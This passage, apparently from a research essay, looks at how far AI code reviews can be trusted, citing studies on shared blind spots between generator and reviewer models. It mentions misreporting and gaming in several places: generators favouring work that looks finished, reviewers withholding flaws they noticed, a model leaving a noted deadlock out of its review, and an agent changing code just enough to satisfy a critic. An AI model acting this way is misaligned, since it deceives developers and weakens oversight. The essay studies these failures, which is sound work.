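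So the generator and the reviewer can both fail to report a flaw, for unrelated reasons. The generator may have learned that work gets more reward if it looks finished, and the reviewer may have learned that doubtful comments do more harm than good. Changing only the generator's reward, for instance with confession training, wouldn't necessarily make the reviewer report more flaws. A developer who wants doubtful findings can ask the reviewer for them, but will also get more false alarms.

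### The Codex reviewer in use

OpenAI's figures from December 2025 are the most direct evidence on a same-model reviewer in daily use. Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote entirely. Authors changed the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of the comments on human-written pull requests. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer is similarly effective on both, and that oversight is "not being meaningfully weakened".

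The two rates are fairly close, but they describe only the comments the reviewer made. Suppose that human-written and Codex-written code each contain 100 flaws. If the reviewer makes 60 useful comments on the human code and 20 on the Codex code, and authors act on half of the comments in each group, both edit rates are 50%. The reviewer would still have missed twice as many flaws in the Codex code. Detecting shared blind spots would require data on the flaws that got no comment, including any in the other 64% of Codex's pull requests.

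Edits are also an imperfect sign that comments were right, because developers may ignore a correct comment about a minor problem or follow a wrong one. Trębacz recalls several comments on her own code that she thought were wrong until she had investigated for about an hour. Experienced engineers hired to judge the comments also had trouble, because the code wasn't theirs. The gap between 46% and 53% might reflect different tasks or different attitudes to AI-written code as much as a difference in the reviewer.

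A controlled experiment was less reassuring. The researchers collected issues that an earlier review model had found and people had confirmed, then varied how many tokens the new reviewer could use to find them. At every token limit, it found more of the known issues in human-written code than in Codex-written code. Its recall also fell faster on Codex's code as the limit decreased.

Blind spots shared by the generator and the reviewer could produce this pattern. It could also arise if Codex fixed the easy bugs before submitting its code, which would leave the reviewer with harder ones on average. Trębacz and colleagues suggest only that model-written code may be harder to verify.

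The test probably understates the problem of shared blind spots because it includes only issues that an earlier OpenAI reviewer had found, which leaves out any kind of flaw that no Codex model can detect. A fairer set would include bugs found by people, by other companies' models or through failures in real use.

OpenAI acknowledges that there is "no clean direct measurement" of whether the reviewer keeps an advantage over the generator. It also watches for models learning to avoid their own checks. Trębacz and colleagues want to train a reviewer to treat code the same whether a person or an AI wrote it. That would help reduce a bias towards AI-written code, but it can't give the model knowledge it lacks.

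### Is a second model better than a second review?

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compares reviews by the same model with reviews by other models. Song reuses the 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors, from his study of fresh-context review. The reviewers were Claude itself, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. The study included 900 review sessions under ten conditions.

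In the main comparison, each piece gets two reviews in new sessions, and a planted error counts as found if at least one review finds it. GPT-5.4 failed to complete one review, so the comparison with two GPT-5.4 reviews covers only 29 pieces.

| Material | Two reviews by | Errors found | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 pieces | Claude and Claude | 64 of 150 | 42.7% |
| All 30 pieces | Claude and GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 | 56.7% |
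| 29 pieces | GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 | 76 of 145 | 52.4% |
| 29 pieces | Claude and GPT-5.4 | 82 of 145 | 56.6% |

The mixed pair clearly beat two Claude reviews, but its lead over two GPT-5.4 reviews was not statistically significant. A single GPT-5.4 review found 64 errors, as many as the two Claude reviews together. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from adding a reviewer that was better on this material, rather than one that was merely different. The small Gemini model's results support this reading, since its reviews scored no higher overall than Claude's own reviews in a new session.

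Some evidence also suggests that the models notice different errors. Two Claude reviews in new sessions shared 52% of their findings, while Claude and GPT-5.4 shared 46%, and Claude and Gemini Flash 37%. (Each figure is a percentage of all the errors that either review found.) Claude's reviews in the original session and in a new one shared 60%. Changing the session seems to have had little effect on which errors Claude found, as one would expect if the weights largely determine which errors it can detect.

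Even the different models missed many of the same errors. In the pairing that found 85 of the 150 errors, Claude on its own missed 94 and GPT-5.4 on its own missed 86. If their misses were unrelated, both would have missed about 54 of the same errors (94 × 86 / 150), but they both missed 65. Their misses were correlated, though this could be because some errors are harder for any reviewer to find.

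On the ten pieces of code, Claude's own reviews in a new session had an F1 of 40.7%, higher than any other model's, whereas on the documents every other model did better than Claude. GPT-5.4's F1 on code was 37.2% when it also saw the original request and 29.8% when it didn't. Claude led on code because it made fewer unsupported claims. GPT-5.4 with the request found slightly more of the planted errors, 40% against Claude's 37%. Song didn't test these differences for statistical significance, and ten pieces of code are too few to establish that a model reviews its own code better than other models do.

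Several problems limit what the study can settle:

- Song is its only author, and the same-model reviews come from his own earlier work, which nobody has peer reviewed.
- Those reviews have no surviving raw output, and Song describes even the records he kept as unverified.
- A program matched findings to errors by line numbers and keywords, and nobody checked the matches by hand. The mix of English and Korean could have distorted these scores too.
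- According to Song's logs, Claude itself planted the errors. They are therefore errors that Claude could think of, and they may include few of its real blind spots.

The last problem matters most for the question of shared awareness. A blind spot is a flaw that the model doesn't recognise as one, so asking the model to invent flaws is a poor way to find its blind spots. Testing on real mistakes in Claude's code might have favoured the other reviewers more.

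*Cross-Model LLM Code Review (2026)* used the models' real mistakes. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each wrote programs, then reviewed their own and each other's. The table counts the programs that went from failing to passing after review, and those that went from passing to failing.

| Writer | Reviewer | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 | 5 |
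| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 | 13 |

When GPT-5.5 reviewed its own programs, it achieved most of what a review by Claude did. So GPT-5.5 could recognise and repair many of its own mistakes, even though the generator and the reviewer had the same weights. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, it fixed no more of them than Claude's own review did and broke ten more. Claude's programs were significantly worse after GPT-5.5's review than with no review.

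Claude was the stronger writer here, so its drafts probably left less to fix. When there is little to fix, a reviewer from any company can do net harm by changing sound code. The harm might be smaller in a product where the reviewer only comments, because a developer could reject the bad suggestions. But a rule such as "always use another company's model" would have helped with one of these writers and hurt with the other.

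### The missing experiment

All of this evidence comes from outputs. If the generator and the reviewer both fail to mention a flaw, the outputs can't show whether they share a blind spot or a habit of silence. To find out, a researcher would have to look at the activations of one model in both roles, for the same flaw. She could do it like this:

1. She has the model write programs for many tasks and records its activations as it writes. She keeps the final reports.
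2. She identifies the flawed programs with thorough tests, marks the faulty lines, and makes a repaired version of each program.
3. In new sessions, she has the same model review the flawed and repaired versions. She records its activations at the same lines and keeps its comments.
4. She trains probes for correctness on other tasks, one for writing and one for reading, and applies them to the flawed lines and their repairs.
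5. For each flaw, she compares the two probe results with what the model reported in each role.

The combinations would point to different explanations.

| Signal while writing | Signal while reading | Reviewer's comment | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Reports the flaw | Shared knowledge |
| Yes | Yes | None | The reviewer holds back what it has noticed |
| Yes | No | None | The information came from the generator's session |
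| No | Yes | Reports the flaw | Reading revealed what writing had not |
| No | No | None | Possibly a shared blind spot |

The second row counts as shared silence only if the generator's final report also omits the flaw. The last row is the least certain, because a probe can miss information that is there. The researcher could strengthen the case for a blind spot by asking the model directly about the line and testing several kinds of probe. If another company's model recognised the same flaw, she would also know that the flaw wasn't too hard for current models to recognise.

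A brief search found no published experiment that follows the same flaw from the generator to the reviewer, so if one exists, it isn't well known. OPENIA covers models writing code, and the probes by Ribeiro and colleagues cover models reading it, but the two studies used different programs and different probes, and neither compared the two roles.

The text before the code differs between the roles, so a probe trained while the model writes code might fail when the model reads it, even if the model represents the flaw in both cases. The researcher would need to train and test each probe within its own role, then test it in the other. A probe might also respond to the review instructions rather than the flaw, so the repaired programs have to go through every step as well.

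The same design could test the effect of the reviewer's training. If the reviewer reported fewer flaws after training for precision, but the probe could still separate flawed from repaired code as well as before, the training would have changed what the model reports without removing its information about the flaws. Bottman and Oblomkov saw something similar in a logic task. OpenAI could run the test on Codex, which uses the same weights to write and review code. Outside researchers would need an open model that can do both jobs well, and enough of its real mistakes to fill every row of the table.

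## How much does a clean AI review tell you?

After a clean review, meaning one with no findings, a developer can usually be more confident in her code. The size of the increase depends on the chance of a flaw before the review (p), the reviewer's recall (r) and its false alarm rate (f).

Take 1,000 changes, 200 of them flawed, and a reviewer with a recall of 70% and a false alarm rate of 10%. (These numbers are invented.) The reviewer misses 60 of the flawed changes and passes 720 of the 800 sound ones. So 60 of the 780 clean reviews, or 7.7%, belong to flawed code. In general,

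P(flawed after a clean review) = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

The clean review has cut the risk from 20% to 7.7%. Further reviews are easier to add if the same result is put as odds, the number of flawed changes for each sound one:

odds after = odds before × (1 − r) / (1 − f).

In this example, the odds that the code is flawed start at 200 to 800. A clean review cuts them to a third (0.3 / 0.9), or 60 to 720. If a reviewer flags flawed and sound code equally often, r equals f and a clean review doesn't change the odds.

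### A second clean review

Suppose a second reviewer has the same rates, and its false alarms are independent of the first one's. It passes 648 of the 720 sound changes. If its misses are also independent, it overlooks 30% of the remaining 60 flawed changes, or 18, and the risk after two clean reviews is 18 / 666, or 2.7%. If it instead overlooks 80% of those 60, 48 remain and the risk is 48 / 696, or 6.9%. The second reviewer has a recall of 70% over all 200 flaws in both cases, so the risk differs only because of which flaws it misses.

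If s is the share of the first reviewer's misses that the second also misses, a second clean review multiplies the odds of a flaw by s / (1 − f). With these rates, it would leave the odds unchanged at s = 0.9. Above that, it would slightly raise them, because the second reviewer would reject a larger share of the sound changes than of the flawed ones.

Adding more reviewers of the same kind doesn't solve this problem. Suppose no copy of the model can detect 40 of the 60 missed flaws. Even if later copies find the other 20, about 472 sound changes and 40 flawed ones get five clean reviews. The risk that a change with five clean reviews is flawed is then 7.8%, about the same as after one.

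In practice, copies of a model probably repeat their false alarms as well. In *RTLReviewBench*, three models each judged the same hardware designs five times, and each model's five verdicts all agreed on 93% to 94% of the designs. Taking the majority verdict never improved accuracy. If every verdict repeated the first, five clean reviews would provide no more evidence than one.

Agreement among many agents can be misleading for the same reason. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a case in which more than 80 agents unanimously agreed that the encryption library OpenSSL had a security flaw that didn't exist, even though some had been told to attack the claim. The paper calls this its most instructive failure and credits a single empirical test, rather than better arguments, with exposing the error.

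*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 1,000 bugs from open-source projects. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs and missed the other half, which people found only after the merge. The best agent, running Claude Opus 5, failed to name 20.4% of the caught bugs and 35.8% of the missed ones in its top five comments, so s for an agent that follows a human reviewer was 0.36. In Song's study, GPT-5.4 missed 65 of the 94 planted errors that Claude had missed, an s of 0.69. The material was too different to rank the two pairings, but in both, the two reviewers' misses were correlated.

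*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents can replace human inspection. It accepts that a model may silently approve code it is unsure about, and that a generator and reviewer from the same family may have the same blind spots. Its main remedy is to require several agents to agree, possibly agents running different models. The evidence for this is mixed:

- Yang and colleagues pooled three reviews by GPT-5.6 Sol, which raised recall by 2.4 percentage points on bugs found before the merge and 4.6 on those found after it, for more than three times the cost. Pooling reviews from three different models gained 1.2 and 3.8 points. Another agent merged the reviews into one list, though, and may have dropped correct findings.
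- *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites a study of 1,000 pull requests in which combining reviews raised F1 by up to 43.67%. But F1 also rises when a vote removes false alarms, which would do nothing for missed bugs.

### Ten models that could barely tell

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested reviewers on real mistakes that coding agents had made and overlooked. Ten agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, worked through chains of 20 requests on Python projects. They submitted their work on each request once they judged it complete, and hidden tests from the projects' developers then checked whether it was.

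Each of the ten models contributed 109 wrong implementations, which either failed the tests for their own request or broke something that had worked before. Cuadron and Gupta paired each one with a correct implementation of the same request, which the same model had written in another attempt. Every model then reviewed all 2,180 implementations. Across the benchmark, nearly every model failed most often by breaking behaviour that the request didn't concern. Models also missed parts of the specification and wrote faulty logic.

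Each review ran in a fresh environment, with nothing to identify the author. The reviewer could write and run its own tests, but it didn't have the hidden tests. It could use up to 60 model calls and 45 minutes of tool running time, and it could accept the code, reject it or abstain.

Seven lenient reviewers (the Claude, GLM and Kimi models) accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations. The three GPT models were strict, and rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. Cuadron and Gupta summarise each reviewer with Youden's J:

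J = (share of wrong code rejected) + (share of correct code accepted) − 1.

This equals r − f if the reviewer always reaches a verdict. A perfect reviewer scores 1, and one that tosses a coin or always gives the same verdict scores 0. Opus 5.5 had the highest J, 0.15, but got both members of a pair right only 19% of the time.

The table compares three of these reviewers with two from *RTLReviewBench*. The last column applies the formula above to code with a 20% chance of being flawed.

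| Study and reviewer | Flawed code accepted | Sound code rejected | J | Risk after a clean review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuadron and Gupta, Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 0.15 | 17.3% |
| Cuadron and Gupta, GPT-5.6 | 54.9% | 41.5% | 0.04 | 19.0% |
| Cuadron and Gupta, GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 0.01 | 19.5% |
| *RTLReviewBench*, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% | 0.95 | 0.9% |
| *RTLReviewBench*, GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% | 0.39 | 1.1% |

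GPT-6 Astra rejected more than half of the code it reviewed, but its approval was almost no evidence that code was correct, because it rejected correct code nearly as often as wrong code. GPT-4.1 rejected sound hardware designs just as often, but it missed so few bugs that its approval was strong evidence a design was sound.

The hardware reviewers had an easier job because they judged small modules against a full specification, and most of the bugs came from older, weaker models. The bugs in Cuadron and Gupta's test had already got past a strong agent that was trying to finish the task correctly. On the same 42 designs in *RTLReviewBench*, the reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 artificial ones. Recall measured on artificial bugs may therefore make a clean review look safer than it is.

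In Cuadron and Gupta's study, the reviewers often seem to have lacked the knowledge they needed to recognise the mistakes. If they had recognised them but kept quiet, their own tests might have exposed the mistakes. But those tests failed the wrong implementation and passed its correct counterpart in only 2% to 13% of pairs. Better elicitation would therefore probably not have helped much, although Cuadron and Gupta didn't examine activations or try other questions, so some hidden awareness remains possible. They also limit their conclusion to reviewers "with the information given here", and a fuller account of what the developers wanted might have helped.

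The GPT models were also more lenient with their own code, although nothing identified it as theirs. They accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations, compared with 37% to 52% of other models', and rejected fewer of their own correct ones. This looks more like a preference for familiar code than better knowledge of their own mistakes, and it persisted in new sessions.

### When is a comment worth making?

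OpenAI's reviewer holds back some of its suspicions on purpose. If S is the saving from a correct comment, V the cost of checking it and F the cost of a false alarm, the rule that Trębacz and colleagues use amounts to commenting only when

P(correct) > (V + F) / (S + F).

Suppose that checking a comment means a loss of 2 units, and a false alarm means a loss of 5 more. For a bug that would cause a loss of 10 units, the reviewer should comment if it is more than about 47% sure (7 / 15). For a bug that would cause a loss of 3 units, it needs to be more than 87.5% sure (7 / 8).

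This rule makes sense for the comments, but it makes a clean review weaker evidence that the code is sound. The reviewer may have been 40% sure of a serious bug, or 80% sure of a small one, without reporting it. Suppose the rule lowers the false alarm rate in the opening example from 10% to 2% and recall from 70% to 50%. Developers would see far fewer wrong comments, but the risk after a clean review would rise from 7.7% to 11.3%.

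Google's Gemini Code Assist is an extreme case. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), 78.0% of its comments were useful, but it detected only 8.1% of the known defects. Even if it never raised a false alarm, a clean review from it would lower a 20% risk of a defect only to 18.7%. The best systems in that benchmark caught about a third of the defects, a much smaller share than the best agent caught in Yang and colleagues' test. The two benchmarks use different bugs, and two of the three review setups in *CR-Bench-v2* couldn't run code or use tools.

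A reviewer can also approve code while describing a problem with it. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), Claude 5.5 models reviewed patches that looked plausible but were wrong. In 106 reviews, the model passed the patch without raising a concern. In another 163, it named a specific functional concern but still passed the patch. It may have decided that the issue being fixed didn't require the behaviour it was concerned about. A developer who reads only the verdict would treat all of these reviews as clean.

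A clean AI review tells you more if the reviewer was asked for more findings. Yang and colleagues told agents to list their findings comprehensively and rank them by severity. This raised the recall of the top five comments by about 4 to 6 percentage points for three of the four models they tried, at a similar cost. It made little difference for Opus 5, which already reported more. They didn't measure false alarms, so their results don't show how much of developers' time this would waste.

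### Over-reliance and escaped bugs

Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance "a serious risk", because teams could treat a clean review as a guarantee. In a later talk, Trębacz said people were already starting to rely on the reviewer as verification. OpenAI says it has seen fewer merged changes that later need a bug fix, which is encouraging, but it gives no figures.

Relying too much on AI review can let through bugs that people would have caught. Yang and colleagues built their collection so that human reviewers had caught half of the bugs, and the best agent caught 71.9%. Together they would have caught 82.1%. If people stopped looking whenever the agent found nothing, the total would fall to 71.9%. AI reviews may also change where people look. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which AI reviews led expert developers to find more minor issues, but no more serious ones, and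 didn't save them time.

Public data from 2026 on bugs that escaped AI review seem to be scarce, but Anthropic has published one detailed case. On March 26 it changed Claude Code to clear the model's older reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug made this happen on every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive, according to the company's account, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026).

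The change had passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests. Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause, and fixed it on April 10. It then ran its reviewer on the faulty pull requests again, this time with all the code repositories needed for context. Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 didn't. This suggests that both the context and the model mattered. But the company already knew which changes were faulty, and one success doesn't show how many correct changes the same setup would wrongly flag.

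Missing context is probably a common reason that reviews miss bugs. The agents that Yang and colleagues tested did up to 25.5% worse on two large industrial code collections, where fewer of the bugs were visible in the diff. Across six leading models, the agent opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of runs but correctly described it in only 56.2%. In one case, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the description of the change both said that it worked. More reviewers wouldn't have helped, since they would have read the same misleading text.

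A clean review means even less if the generator can keep revising until it gets one. *Meet Jules' sharpest critic and most valuable ally* (Korevec, Hassen and Zhang, 2025) describes such a loop in Google's coding agent Jules. A critic checks each change and can keep flagging problems until it finds none, and the developer receives the code only after that. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 changes are flawed and the critic catches 140 of them, but Jules properly repairs only 70 and alters the other 70 just enough to satisfy the critic. Including the 60 that the critic missed, 130 of the 1,000 delivered changes are still flawed, and all 1,000 have a clean review. Google still tells users to review the code carefully.

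### Which remedy fits which case?

A clean review doesn't show which of the four cases of awareness applies, so it is safest to start with checks from outside the model. For example, a test with 101 items exposes the error in `page_count` whether or not the model knows about it.

If nothing in the model marks the flaw, such checks are the only one of these remedies that can work. When Cuadron and Gupta told agents only that verification had failed, and allowed one round of repair after each failed request, the average share of chains completed rose from 51% to 59%. They also tried naming the failing tests, with two models, and one round of repair then helped about as much as three rounds with the bare message. The repairs took 47 to 294 extra model calls per chain and sometimes broke other things. The larger problem is that somebody has to know the result is wrong, and models can't yet be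 trusted to write the tests alone. When four models wrote tests from the specification, the correct human implementation passed only 30% to 56% of the test suites.

A specification can supply knowledge that neither the generator nor the reviewer has, such as the order of day and month in another company's dates. It can also make a proof possible. For `page_count`, with a total of zero or more and a positive page size, it could require

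pages × size ≥ total and (pages − 1) × size < total.

With 101 items at 10 per page, the flawed function returns 10 pages and fails the first condition, because 10 pages hold only 100 items. The repaired one returns 11 and meets both conditions. A solver such as Z3, which Blain and Noiseux used to prove overflows, can search for any values that break the conditions, so nobody has to think of trying 101. But a proof covers only what the specification states, and writing a specification for a large system takes a lot of skilled work. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues for specifications because AI reviewers tend to miss the same bugs. It cites an industrial trial in which basing reviews on human-written specifications raised developers' adoption of the suggestions by 90.9% compared with an ordinary AI reviewer. This doesn't show how many more bugs the reviews caught.

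When a model's activations contain a signal of a flaw that the model doesn't use, a probe could flag the code for a closer look. Running a probe takes little extra compute, because the model computes its activations anyway. Training one requires access to those activations and many reliably labeled programs, so in practice only the model's developer can do it unless the model is open. The evidence is also weak where it matters most, because probes had little advantage when Ribeiro and colleagues used them to choose among a model's own attempts. A mediocre probe could still be useful if it missed different flaws than the reviewer did. In the opening example, a probe that caught 40% of the flawed programs the reviewer missed and wrongly flagged 20% of sound ones would lower the risk from 7.7% to 5.9%. The second reviewer with correlated misses lowered it only to 6.9%, although it raised half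 as many false alarms.

If a model will name the flaw when asked, the cheapest remedy is to ask it directly in a new session. In two of the experiments described earlier, models recognised most of the flaws in their own code, though neither published a false alarm rate, and GPT-5 was better at judging its patches in a new conversation. A thorough review by Opus 5 cost Yang and colleagues $2.97 and took about ten minutes on average, and smaller models cost much less. Of the 232 reviews that rejected a patch in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, 216 included a demonstration a developer could check, such as an input and the output it produced. But asking is unlikely to be enough for mistakes like those Cuadron and Gupta collected.

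When a model notes a flaw but doesn't report it, the remedies that fit most closely are honesty training and inspecting the model's reasoning. OpenAI's confession training worked well on word counts, but hardly anyone has tested such training on ordinary bugs. Only people who can train the model can use this kind of training, and they have to watch for side effects such as the weaker instruction-following that Li and colleagues found.

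Reading the chain of thought needs no training, but a person or another model has to get through a long text that many products hide. Reading it would have exposed the deadlock that GPT-5.5 noted and then left out of its review. A company that already filters its reviewer's findings could keep the rejected ones in a separate list for developers to check when a change is risky enough to justify the extra work.
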